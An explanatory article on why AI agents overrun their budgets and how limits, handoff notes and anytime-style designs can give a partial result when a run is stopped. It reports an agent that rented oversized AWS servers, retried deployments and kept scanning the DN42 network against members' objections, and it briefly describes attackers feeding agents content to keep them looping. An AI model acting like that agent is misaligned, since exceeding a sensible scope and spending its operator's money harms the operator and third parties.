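# Stopping a runaway AI agent at its budget limit and returning a partial result

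## How an agent loop spends its budget and how a run can end

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, a code editor or a payment system. The model's output at each step determines whether the run continues, so nothing in the basic design guarantees that it will end. Agent software therefore commonly lets the operator set a budget, which is a limit on the steps, tokens, time or money a run may use. When the run reaches that limit, the software stops it and, in many designs, returns a partial result, such as the findings, draft or completed actions so far. This resembles a fail-safe, a design that ends in a harmless state when something goes wrong. Whether it is one depends on what the limit counts, what the software returns, and what the agent was doing when it stopped.

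### The loop

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find the cheapest of ten suppliers for a batch of steel brackets. The software sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to open the first supplier's price page. The software opens the page, appends its text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then responds with a call to open the next supplier's page. In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and the result goes back to the model. Once the model has all ten prices, it writes an answer without calling another tool, which is how a run normally ends. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, the loop runs until the model produces a response with no tool calls.

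Suppose the eighth supplier's site returns a login page for every request. The model may request the page again, search for a copy elsewhere, try a reseller and then return to the login page. Each attempt is reasonable on its own. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other agent steps without an effective termination condition. "Runaway loop" is a slightly broader term for any agent loop that keeps spending or acting without progress and has no effective stopping condition.

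A limit somewhere in the program doesn't rule this out. Hou and colleagues point out that developers sometimes put the limit outside the path that repeats. If the tool that opens web pages has its own retry routine, it can request the login page all night and use only one step of a twenty-step cap on the model.

### What a budget counts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal contract that sets limits in advance on what an agent may consume. Its example budgets include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 iterations and 5 dollars of external cost, as well as limits on compute time and total duration. The contract ends as soon as any one of these runs out.

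Different units catch different failures. Steps are easy to count, but one step may read a short price list and the next a 200-page catalogue. Tokens, the pieces of text that models process (roughly three quarters of an English word each), follow the model's workload more closely but miss a tool that hangs without producing text, which a time limit catches. The operator usually cares about money, but the price of a model call is only available once the response has arrived.

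Anthropic advises developers who set a step limit to count one turn for each round of tool calls plus one for the final text. If a buyer set a limit of ten steps to check ten suppliers, the agent would open all ten price pages, one per turn, and then stop with an error and no answer.

A hard limit is a budget that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model decides. A budget warning only tells the model how much remains. The warning can be useful, since a model told that it has two steps left may skip the login page and write up the nine prices it can get. But it can't stop the model from exceeding the budget. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a token budget stated in the prompt when it was tight.

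A run can also slightly exceed a hard limit. The Agent SDK compares spending with the cap after each response arrives, because the cost isn't known until then. Anthropic warns that spending can pass the cap by the cost of that one response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents started by the main one) spend before they stop. An operator who must never pay more than a given sum has to set the cap somewhat below it.

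### Why long runs get expensive

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends the history again each time. If every step adds c tokens, the first step reads c tokens, the next reads 2c, and step n reads nc. The total over n steps is

c + 2c + … + nc = c · n(n + 1)/2.

With c = 2,000, the agent reads 110,000 tokens over ten steps and 10.1 million over a hundred, about 92 times as many.

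Providers reduce this cost by caching the processed history and charging less to read it again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a cached read costs 10% of the normal input price on most Claude models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows $0.40 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $8.00 for fresh input.

The discount is large, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve. Take Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. Without a cache, the hundred-step run costs about $40 in input. With one, the 200,000 tokens of new text cost $1.00 to write into the cache and the 9.9 million tokens of repeated reading cost $1.98, so the input comes to just under $3. The ten-step run costs about 12 cents on the same basis. Ten times the steps now cost 25 times as much, and by step 100 the repeated reading already accounts for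 two thirds of the input bill. (This leaves out the model's own output and assumes that the cache never expires between steps.)

exe.dev, a company that makes a coding agent, found costs consistent with this arithmetic when it broke down one of its own ordinary programming sessions. Cached reads made up half the cost by the time the conversation reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% of the $12.93 total at the end. This was a single conversation, and the model charged a tenth of its input price for cached reads at the time. At some of the prices above, cached reads would take longer to reach half the cost. The company also notes that cost grows with the number of tokens times the number of calls. Fetching the same 200,000 tokens of material in 20 steps of 10,000 instead of 100 steps of 2,000 would mean reading 2.1 million tokens instead of 10.1 million. Runaway loops tend to take many small steps,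 which is the more expensive pattern.

The growth is limited because a model can process only so many tokens at once. At 2,000 tokens a step, a context window of one million tokens fills up after 500 steps. The run can still continue, because the Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation approaches the limit.

The largest set of measurements comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair tasks, using an agent that carried its full history from round to round. In a closer study of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads used the most tokens and cost the most in every phase.

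The spread in cost between runs matters more than the average when choosing a limit. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on the same task with the same model cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it cost 30 times as much. The models' advance estimates of their own usage were too low, and their correlation with actual usage never exceeded 0.39. A limit set near the typical cost will therefore cut off some runs that would have succeeded.

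Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, while in the expensive runs agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The models also used more tokens on the tasks they all failed than on the tasks they all solved. This suggests that much of what a limit cuts off is wasted effort. The evidence is only suggestive because the study compared runs that ended by themselves, not runs stopped halfway, and all eight models date from 2025.

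### Six endings

When the supplier agent reaches its limit with seven prices in hand, the software can do several things.

| Ending | What happens at the limit | What the buyer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare error | The software ends the loop and reports the limit | An error message, no prices |
| Abrupt kill | The operating system or operator ends the process at once, perhaps in mid-action | Nothing, possibly not even a reason |
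| Forced answer | The software switches off the tools and requires a final answer | A recommendation drawn from seven prices |
| Handoff note | The agent writes down what it did, what it did not do and where to resume | Seven prices, three suppliers still to check, no claim to have finished |
| Pause for a human | The software saves the run and asks whether to continue | A question, and a run that can go on |
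| Undoing the work | The software reverses the actions the agent has taken | The situation as it was before the run, minus the money spent |

These endings can be combined. For example, a pause works better with a handoff note. Graceful termination means any orderly ending that returns an output and states why the run stopped, so an abrupt kill or a bare error doesn't count.

The work can survive even when a run ends with only an error message. In the Agent SDK, a run that hits its turn or dollar limit returns no final text, but it returns a stop reason (a machine-readable field that gives the cause), the cost so far and a session number. A developer can use that number to resume the run with its earlier context restored. The seven prices therefore still exist, but a buyer who sees only the error message can't know that.

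A stop reason may not show how much of the task a run completed. Ye and Tan's contracts end as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside, with no state for "partly done". A run that found seven prices before its tokens ran out counts as violated, just like a run that found none, unless seven prices are enough to meet the success criteria.

A forced answer or a model-written handoff note also needs one more model call, which has to read the whole history. After 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, that history is about 200,000 tokens long. Someone has to reserve part of the budget beforehand, or the run will reach its limit with nothing left for this call.

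### When stopping is safe

IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea of a fail-safe to late nineteenth-century railway signalling, where engineers arranged the circuits so that a broken wire or failed relay made the signal show "stop". In general, a fail-safe system enters a safe state chosen in advance when any component fails. Train brakes likewise are held off by air pressure, so a burst pipe applies them. These designs work because a stationary train is safe in nearly all circumstances.

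An aircraft in flight has no state in which its flight computer can safely shut down. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* describes fighter aircraft that are unstable by design and can go out of control unless the computer supplies correct inputs every 40 to 100 milliseconds. A flight computer that switched itself off after a fault would destroy the aircraft, so designers of such systems aim for "fail-operational" behaviour. The Space Shuttle's computers, for example, had to carry on with the full mission after any one failure and still land the vehicle safely after any two.

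Their account of jet engines is perhaps more instructive for agents. An engine controller may shut its engine down after a fault because the aircraft has other engines. Switching off a different component on the same aircraft would be fatal if nothing else could do its job.

An agent that only reads price pages can stop at any point, and the worst outcome is an incomplete comparison. If the buyer has also authorised it to cancel the old supply contract and place a new order, stopping between those two actions leaves the factory without a supplier. A budget counter has no information about which actions the agent has completed, so it could stop the agent there.

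### Safety, liveness and four conditions

Program verification, the field that proves what a program can and cannot do, distinguishes two kinds of claim. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing may be harmless. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting train eventually gets a clear signal. A railway with every signal stuck at "stop" satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property, because the waiting trains never get a clear signal.

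"Spending never exceeds B" is a safety property. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and a counter can prevent it by stopping the run in time, without understanding the task. "A useful answer arrives" is a liveness property. An answer might still come at the next step no matter how long the run has gone without one, and stopping the run doesn't help produce it.

With a deadline, the requirement becomes "a useful answer arrives before B is spent." This is formally a safety property, because a run that violates it does so at a definite moment. The deadline doesn't make the requirement easier to enforce, because the counter can only stop the run, and stopping at B without a useful answer violates the requirement. The answer has to come from an extra turn at the end or from a method that always has a valid answer ready, such as an anytime algorithm.

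For a budget stop with a partial result to count as a sound fail-safe, four conditions have to hold:

1. Spending stays under the limit.
2. Something usable comes back.
3. The status of the result is truthful: a reader, or another program, can tell that the work is unfinished.
4. The outside world is in a consistent state.

They can fail separately. In the supplier case, a bare error stays within the limit and accurately reflects how the run ended, but gives the buyer nothing to use. A forced answer that reads "Supplier D is the cheapest", without mentioning the three suppliers the agent never reached, is usable but misleading. Software can attach a truthful stop reason without the model's help, because the software stopped the run. Consistency is harder to ensure. If the agent has cancelled the old contract but not yet placed the new order, a person or a program that still has a budget must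 act to fix the problem.

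## Runaway loops on record and what a limit would have changed

An accounting agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted ongoing business transactions. No attacker was involved. The figures come from Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), a news article about *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

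*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail on the case. Churchill runs Workloft Labs, which operates its own agents, and he credits the details to the Mandiant report. A global financial-services company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and given it direct read and write access to its billing databases. One record contained a corrupted null value (a null marks an empty database field). The agent called a formatting tool on the record, the tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record, paying for more calls with every attempt. Neither article identifies the company or the services the agent was paying for.

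### Fifty calls in twelve seconds

The agent made 15,000 calls an hour, or 250 a minute, so a cap of 50 calls would have stopped it after 12 seconds. At an average of $3.33 a call, the bill would have been about $167 instead of $50,000. These estimates assume that the calls were evenly spaced and all cost the same.

The calls probably did not all cost the same. At Claude Opus 5.5's uncached price of $4 per million input tokens, the average of $3.33 per call buys about 830,000 tokens, which is most of a one-million-token context window. Either the agent was sending a very long history with each call, or much of the money went on something other than model input. If the long history was the cause, the first 50 calls cost far less than average, and the cap would have kept the bill well below $167.

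The pace also affects where the cap has to be placed. A model usually takes seconds to produce a response, so one conversation could hardly make four calls a second. Many calls probably ran in parallel, either through subagents or through a tool that made its own calls.

In that case, a cap of 50 works only if every call counts towards the same total. If 100 subagents each had their own cap of 50, the software would allow 5,000 calls, costing about $16,700. If a tool was making the calls, a cap on the model's steps might have counted only a few of them.

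A cap of 50 calls would be too low for a ledger with several hundred anomalies, which needs more than that even when nothing goes wrong. The operator would have to set the total higher or limit something narrower, such as three attempts per record. Churchill suggests a cap on the rate of calls as well as on the total, and imagines it stopping the agent at call 200. By then the agent would have run for 48 seconds and spent about $670. He also wants the agent to stop and call a person as soon as it meets an error it can't resolve.

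If an alert had gone out at $100 and someone had stopped the agent ten minutes later, the bill for this run would have been about $8,400. Churchill therefore goes slightly too far, in this case, by dismissing dashboards and spending alerts on the grounds that they report money already spent. But while alerts and caps both need a real-time meter, an alert also needs a person who reacts within minutes.

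### What the operator could have learned

A bare error after 50 calls would have saved nearly all the money and left the operator with a puzzle. The corrupted record would still be in the ledger, and the next run would hit it again. A useful handoff note for this run would be short:

- the number of the record that failed, and the null value in it
- the error from the formatting tool and the corrections the agent had tried
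- the anomalies it had already reconciled
- every change it had made to the billing databases
- the record at which to resume

The software can copy the record number, the error and the list of database changes from its log of the calls into a note. A person could then use the note to repair one record and restart the run.

The cap does much less to protect the business transactions. Fewer calls mean fewer chances to disrupt something, but the agent could write to live databases from its first call, and a harmful change uses no more of the budget than a harmless one. Churchill's remedy is to restrict access, so that the agent proposes a correction to the ledger and a person or a separate check applies it.

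### A slow loop on a prepaid balance

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes a loop that ran up just under $500 on his own account. After a glitch erased his chats, he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project, and the agent began reviewing the same data over and over. It ran on a computer at home while he travelled in Europe for two weeks with a poor connection. He noticed the loop when he saw that OpenAI was charging him $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day.

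A prepaid balance is normally a hard limit, because the agent has to stop when the credit runs out. Albergotti had turned that limit off, without thinking of it as one, by letting his account buy another $5 of credit whenever the balance ran low and never setting a maximum. The loop used up nearly a hundred of these top-ups.

On its worst days this loop cost a little over $4 an hour, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the accounting agent's pace, so it would never have triggered a cap on the rate of spending. A $50 monthly cap on total spending would have stopped the agent after ten top-ups, within about half a day at the fastest pace. Albergotti usually spent little, so he could have set such a cap without much risk to his ordinary work.

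Stopping would also have been safe here, as far as his account shows, since the agent was rereading data and not changing anything. Ideally, the agent would probably have paused with a short note saying that it had reviewed the material several times, summarizing what it had found, and asking whether to continue. The cause is less certain. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", but a model's account of why an earlier run went wrong is weak evidence. OpenAI did not give a refund.

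### Servers that a token limit does not count

On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the code-hosting site of DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The account described itself as an AI agent whose user, JertLinc, had asked it to register with DN42. Lan Tian (2026) recounts what followed from the point of view of the network's members in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The episode ended about a day later with a $6,531.30 bill from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

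Cross (2026) gives the fullest account of the spending in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, though it deserves some caution because Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator. According to Cross, the agent planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case of failures. It rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory, when a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. But most of the bill came from retries. When the deployment ran into errors, the agent resubmitted the same deployment file, and each attempt created duplicate servers and load balancers (machines that spread traffic across servers). AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

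A token limit would have counted almost none of this spending. A model call that reads 10,000 tokens costs about four cents at the Opus 5.5 price, whether it outputs a message or an order for five large servers. The servers then cost money by the hour without any further model calls. The bill grew by an average of $272 an hour over the whole day, and no counter inside the agent loop would have registered that growth.

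Stopping the agent doesn't stop the servers. If a step limit had ended the run in the evening and the operator had looked at it eight hours later, the servers could have cost about another $2,200 at the average rate. The handoff note for such a run therefore has to begin with a list of everything that is still running and costing money. Without that list, the operator might read "limit reached" and assume the spending had stopped.

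Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, reports that practitioners warn that cloud billing lags about a day behind an agent's spending. A dollar limit that relied on the bill would have triggered at about the time the operator found out anyway. The limit would have to check each order before it is placed. When the agent requests a server, the software would multiply the list price by the longest time the server may run, and refuse the request if the result exceeds the remaining budget. Cross recommends something similar, with a person's approval for any order above a set cost. The contracts that Ye and Tan propose have a line for external cost, but it only helps if someone sets up the software to check orders against it.

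Cross also presents the case as an agent that resisted shutdown, but the facts don't support this, because the agent stopped when its operator shut it down. It had carried on when members of the network tried to deter it, but they had no authority over it.

A cap of $100 could have contained all three runs, but in each case it would have had to count something different.

| Case | Bill | Average pace | Time to reach $100 | What the cap has to count |
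| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | $833 a minute | 7 seconds | All paid calls, including those by subagents and tools |
| Codex loop | Just under $500 | About $4 an hour on the worst days | About a day | Top-ups, added together over days |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | $272 an hour | 22 minutes | Servers, at the moment the agent orders them |

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

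*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which an agent overran its budget. Khan, an independent researcher, found them in public issues on GitHub, where many developers host code and report faults. The incidents come from 21 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Each entry quotes the issue and a statement by a user or maintainer, and gives the loss in dollars if someone reported one.

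The catalogue has 47 further entries that are not incidents. Of these, 28 are gaps in a framework's controls that its maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature that the framework lacked, and 5 are borderline. Two people independently sorted the entries into four classes (incidents and these three) and agreed on 89% of them, so the count of 63 incidents doesn't depend on one person's judgement. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.84.

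The causes are less settled. Khan sorts the entries into eight mechanisms but calls the division exploratory, and the two raters reached a kappa of only 0.44. They agreed well on just two mechanisms: operators who couldn't see what a run was costing, and images or other media that multiplied the cost. The figures for missing limits are also hard to reconcile. Khan describes all 47 supplementary entries as evidence of frameworks without a budget control, yet assigns only about 12 of the 110 entries to the mechanism of that name. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the share of overruns that a simple cap would have prevented.

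In 11 incidents, an agent handed work to several subagents at once, and they all spent from the same budget. Suppose $10 is left and five subagents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 and makes a $4 call, so together they spend $20, twice what was left, even though each one respected the limit. Khan proposes reserving the money for each call before it goes out.

Khan says the catalogue doesn't measure how common overruns are. The search looked only for overruns, so the catalogue has no normal runs to compare them with. It also leaves out closed platforms, and a company has little reason to post on GitHub about an agent that goes wrong in a private ledger. The catalogue does show, as three anecdotes could not, that the same kind of failure recurs in projects built independently.

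### Loops that are visible in source code

Hou and colleagues looked for agents that could run away, whether or not they ever had. Their static analyser, IAL-Scan, examines a program's source code without running it. It translates a project's Python files into a common description of the model calls, tool calls, loops, retries and limits. Because the agent's framework, rather than the developer's own code, often decides when to call a tool or pass work to another agent, IAL-Scan also models how eight common frameworks behave. It then traces paths that lead back to their starting point, and raises an alert if such a path has no effective limit and either contains a costly call or makes the stored history grow.

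Hou and colleagues ran it on 6,549 agent repositories. They checked its 74 alerts by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

The worked example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. A function there asks a model for a response and checks why the model stopped. If the model has requested a web search, the function adds the request and a reply to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. The code includes a "break" command, but it only ends the inner loop that goes through the list of requested tools. The outer loop has no maximum number of iterations and no timeout.

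The function also sits inside a wrapper that the rest of the program treats as the model. Fifty rounds of searching look like one slow model call from outside the wrapper, so a limit on the agent's steps probably wouldn't count them, just as it doesn't count retries inside a tool.

Similar loops can arise from recursive calls, cycles in a workflow, retry routines, tools that call the agent again, and agents that delegate to each other. The confirmed failures all lack an effective limit by definition, but the common frameworks do offer limits. LangChain and CrewAI have a maximum number of iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, AutoGen has termination conditions, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error after a maximum number of turns. LangChain warns in its documentation that switching its limit off may cause an infinite loop. According to Hou and colleagues, developers leave such limits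 out, misuse them or choose values that don't constrain anything.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but this is not a failure rate, because the manual check covered only the tool's 74 alerts. It found that 92% of them were correct, but it could not show how many loops the tool missed. Hou and colleagues also exclude loops in which the code is properly bounded but the model makes no progress. That would rule out the supplier agent that keeps requesting a login page until its twentieth step, and perhaps Albergotti's Codex loop.

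The figure could also overstate the problem, because a confirmed failure is a path that could repeat without limit, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. The bisheng function, for example, ends as soon as the model stops requesting searches, as presumably happens in most runs.

### Loops that outsiders provoke

An outsider can set off a loop without access to the agent's code. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only supply ordinary inputs, such as a request, a document, a link or a support ticket. If the agent's next step depends on what it reads, the right content can keep it retrying, searching or delegating.

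SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a runaway loop simulated by Forcepoint, a data-security company. A research agent consulted a source that answered every query with more topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, and it stopped only because the demonstration ended. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how deeply it could follow topics, and a circuit breaker, which ends a run when tasks multiply too fast. It made one call and spent two cents.

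The simulation tested all three safeguards together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. An agent also can't produce much of a research report with one tool call. With tight limits, an attacker can no longer run up the bill but may still be able to stop the agent from doing its job. Whether the user gets anything then depends on what the software returns. Forcepoint had not seen this attack outside its own tests.

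OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, moved uncontrolled consumption from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. Its example is a long session in which the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the session costs about $25. No single request looks unusual, so a per-request limit never triggers, and many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

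DN42 members tried something similar by hand. Cross reports that they fed the agent misleading information and endless text to exhaust its context, and Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's AWS traffic. According to Cross, the agent's own retries still caused most of the bill.

A step limit in a company's own software doesn't stop someone who steals its access keys, because the thief can call the model without going through that software. Wiggers reports that attackers obtained the access keys of a three-person agency and ran up a $14,000 AWS bill in one day by calling Claude models directly. Forcepoint advises setting budgets for each key, user and team, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*. Those budgets also apply to calls made without an agent.

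## Anytime algorithms and whether an agent behaves like one

When an agent reaches its budget limit, the software can return only what the run has produced so far. How useful that partial result is depends on how the work builds up over time. Researchers in robot planning and real-time computing studied this problem from the late 1980s and worked out what a program needs for people to rely on its unfinished results.

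### Quality as a function of time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot must classify each object after it appears and before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the classification is worthless once the object has gone. The time available varies from object to object.

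They proposed a class of algorithms for such problems and called them anytime algorithms. A system can suspend and resume these algorithms with negligible overhead, or stop them at any time and still get an answer. The answers improve in a well-behaved way with more time.

A performance profile describes that improvement by giving the expected quality of the answer after a given amount of computing time. Suppose the supplier agent opens the ten price pages in random order and always keeps the lowest price so far. After k pages, it has found the cheapest supplier with probability k/10, and the expected rank of the best supplier it has found is 11/(k + 1), where rank 1 is the cheapest. The expected rank is 5.5 after one page, 2.2 after four, 1.4 after seven and 1 after ten. Going from one page to four improves the expected rank by 3.3 places, but going from seven to ten improves it by only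 0.4, a pattern Dean and Boddy call diminishing returns.

They contrast it with "one-shot" improvement, where the answer is worth nothing until the procedure finishes and doesn't improve afterwards. The supplier search has a one-shot profile if the agent writes its comparison only at the end and the software returns only the agent's final text. The same search can have either profile, depending partly on what the software saves along the way.

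Dean and Boddy expect one-shot procedures to do well when the available time varies little and the designer has tuned the procedure to the average. For agents, the variation is mainly in the time a task needs, which differs even between runs of the same model on the same task. A one-shot agent with a fixed limit will therefore sometimes return nothing on a task that it would have finished on another try.

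The profile also helps divide a budget. When returns diminish, Dean and Boddy's scheduler gives each slice of time to the problem where that time adds the most. A buyer with two unfinished comparisons, one at two pages and one at seven, should use the next page for the first.

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control systems composed of several anytime algorithms. This kind of control requires a way to measure the quality of a program's results as well as a way to interrupt it, because without that measure there is no performance profile to plan with. Quality also shouldn't fall with time, or a later interruption could return a worse answer. A program that can measure quality while it runs can prevent this by storing its best answer so far and returning that one. The supplier agent can do so because it can compare two prices, but an agent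 that writes essays has no equally simple test.

### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still return its current answer. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024), following Russell and Zilberstein (1991), defines a contract algorithm as one that receives the exact amount of computing time it will have as part of its input. An agent told to write a market report in forty steps might spend the first thirty collecting material, so if the software stops it at step 25, it will have notes but no report.

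Russell and Zilberstein also showed how to build an interruptible system from a contract algorithm. The system runs the algorithm with a budget of 1, then restarts it with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the longest finished run. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because all the time spent on that run is lost.

| Current run | Time at which it would finish | Longest finished run just before then | Time spent per unit of finished run |
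| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

Just before time 15, for example, the runs of length 1, 2 and 4 have finished and the run of length 8 has not. In general, the run of length 2ⁱ would finish at time 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1, and the longest finished run just before then has length 2ⁱ⁻¹. The ratio is

(2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ⁱ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ⁱ⁻¹,

which approaches 4 but never reaches it. As *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) puts the guarantee, an interruption at time t always leaves a finished run of length at least t/4. It holds only once the first run has finished, since an earlier interruption finds no result at all.

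Doubling the run length each time gives a lower worst-case ratio than any other constant growth rate. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3. According to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), Zilberstein and colleagues later proved that no schedule achieves a ratio below 4 for a single problem on a single processor. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

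The factor applies to time, not quality. Interruption reduces quality very little if the contract algorithm's profile is already flat at t/4, but the whole answer may be missing if the task needs more time than that.

To use this method with an agent, an operator would have to double the tokens, not the steps. Without caching, doubling the steps of a long run roughly quadruples the tokens, so b = 4 and the worst ratio rises to 16/3, or about 5.3. The task must also be safe to start again, as it is when the agent only reads price pages but not when each run would place the same order.

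A hard limit is usually an easier problem than the one this method solves, because the operator sets the limit before the run starts. An agent that planned reliably for a known budget would be a good contract algorithm and would avoid the factor-of-four overhead. But models often overrun a stated budget and predict their own usage poorly. Some interruptions are also unpredictable, such as when other agents use up a shared budget or a user presses "stop".

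### A mandatory part and an optional part

Real-time systems, such as those that control machinery, have fixed deadlines. Liu, Lin and colleagues (1991), in *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations*, describe a technique that gives the user an approximate result of acceptable quality whenever the exact one can't be ready in time. In the basic model, described in *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results*, the designer divides each task into a mandatory part, which produces an acceptable result, and an optional part, which refines it. The system may stop the task at any time after the mandatory part is complete.

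Suppose the buyer's company requires at least three quotes for any purchase. The first three prices are then mandatory and the other seven are optional. If the limit stops the agent after seven prices, the buyer has a valid but imperfect basis for ordering. If it stops the agent after two, the run has failed, even if the agent returns those prices in a neat table. The model thus requires a minimum usable result, which someone has to define before the run. The operator can also check the limit in advance, because a budget that doesn't cover the mandatory part is too small for the task.

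The approximate result may create more work for later tasks. *Algorithms for Scheduling Real-Time Tasks with Input Error and End-to-End Deadlines* (Feng and Liu, 1997) studies chains of tasks in which each task uses the previous one's output. When a task receives imprecise input, both its mandatory and its optional part may take longer. If a second agent has to negotiate with the cheapest of ten suppliers but receives only seven prices, it may first have to look up the other three. Both agents can stay within their own limits even though the second uses up part of what the first saved.

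### Thirty models told that time is up

*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a measured performance profile for language models. It tested 30 open models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 math problems from high school to early college level. The models had no tools, so each run was a single response with a strict limit on its length.

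Sun and colleagues enforced the limit in two ways. In one, they cut the response off at the limit and looked for an answer in whatever the model had written. In the other, they interrupted the model 25 tokens before the limit and inserted the words "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:", and the model then completed the sentence. They had explained in the prompt what the model should do when this message appeared.

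Interrupting the model with a message gave higher accuracy than a plain cut-off for every combination of problem set and prompt style, until the budget was large enough for the plain cut-off to match or overtake it. A plain cut-off often leaves a calculation with no answer, even if the model was close to one. Setting aside 25 tokens for the answer was enough here because the answers were single numbers or short expressions.

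The order in which a model worked also mattered. With one prompt, it reasoned step by step before answering. With another, it gave a quick answer, then verified and corrected it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models of the same size: Qwen-2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-following model, and QwQ-32B, which its developers trained to reason at length.

| Problems and token limit | Qwen-2.5, step by step | Qwen-2.5, answer first | QwQ, step by step | QwQ, answer first |
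| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 50 | 36.2 | 57.6 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, 150 | 56.3 | 88.8 | 45.7 | 60.9 |
| MATH500, 100 | 38.4 | 50.2 | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| MATH500, 200 | 46.2 | 60.4 | 35.6 | 42.6 |

With 4,096 tokens and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen-2.5 reached 95.9% on GSM8K and 81.0% on MATH500, and QwQ reached 95.5% and 82.0%. The two models score almost the same at this full budget but differ widely at a small one. On the harder problems, doubling QwQ's limit from 100 to 200 tokens with step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by less than one point. QwQ's accuracy is nearly flat at first and rises much later as the limit grows, so it behaves more like a one-shot procedure than one with diminishing returns.

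Asking for an answer first changes the performance profile without changing the model. The first answer and the work that follows it resemble the mandatory and optional parts of imprecise computation. On GSM8K at 150 tokens, answering first raised Qwen-2.5's accuracy from a little over half to almost 90%. It helped less on MATH500, where a quick answer is more likely to be wrong, and made only a limited difference when Sun and colleagues tested the Qwen-2.5 models on planning questions.

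A larger model can also be the worse choice under a tight limit. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model scored 48.1% at 150 tokens and the 14-billion model scored 39.0%, although the larger model scored higher at the full budget. The smaller model's responses were about 14% shorter, so it was further along at 150 tokens. An operator who picks a model by its score without a limit may pick the wrong one for runs that often reach their limit.

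These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The tasks are also unusually well suited to a forced answer, since a model can guess a number at any point. A video agent that must choose among fixed answers can also guess at any point, but an agent halfway through rebuilding a database cannot.

### Drafts that do not get better

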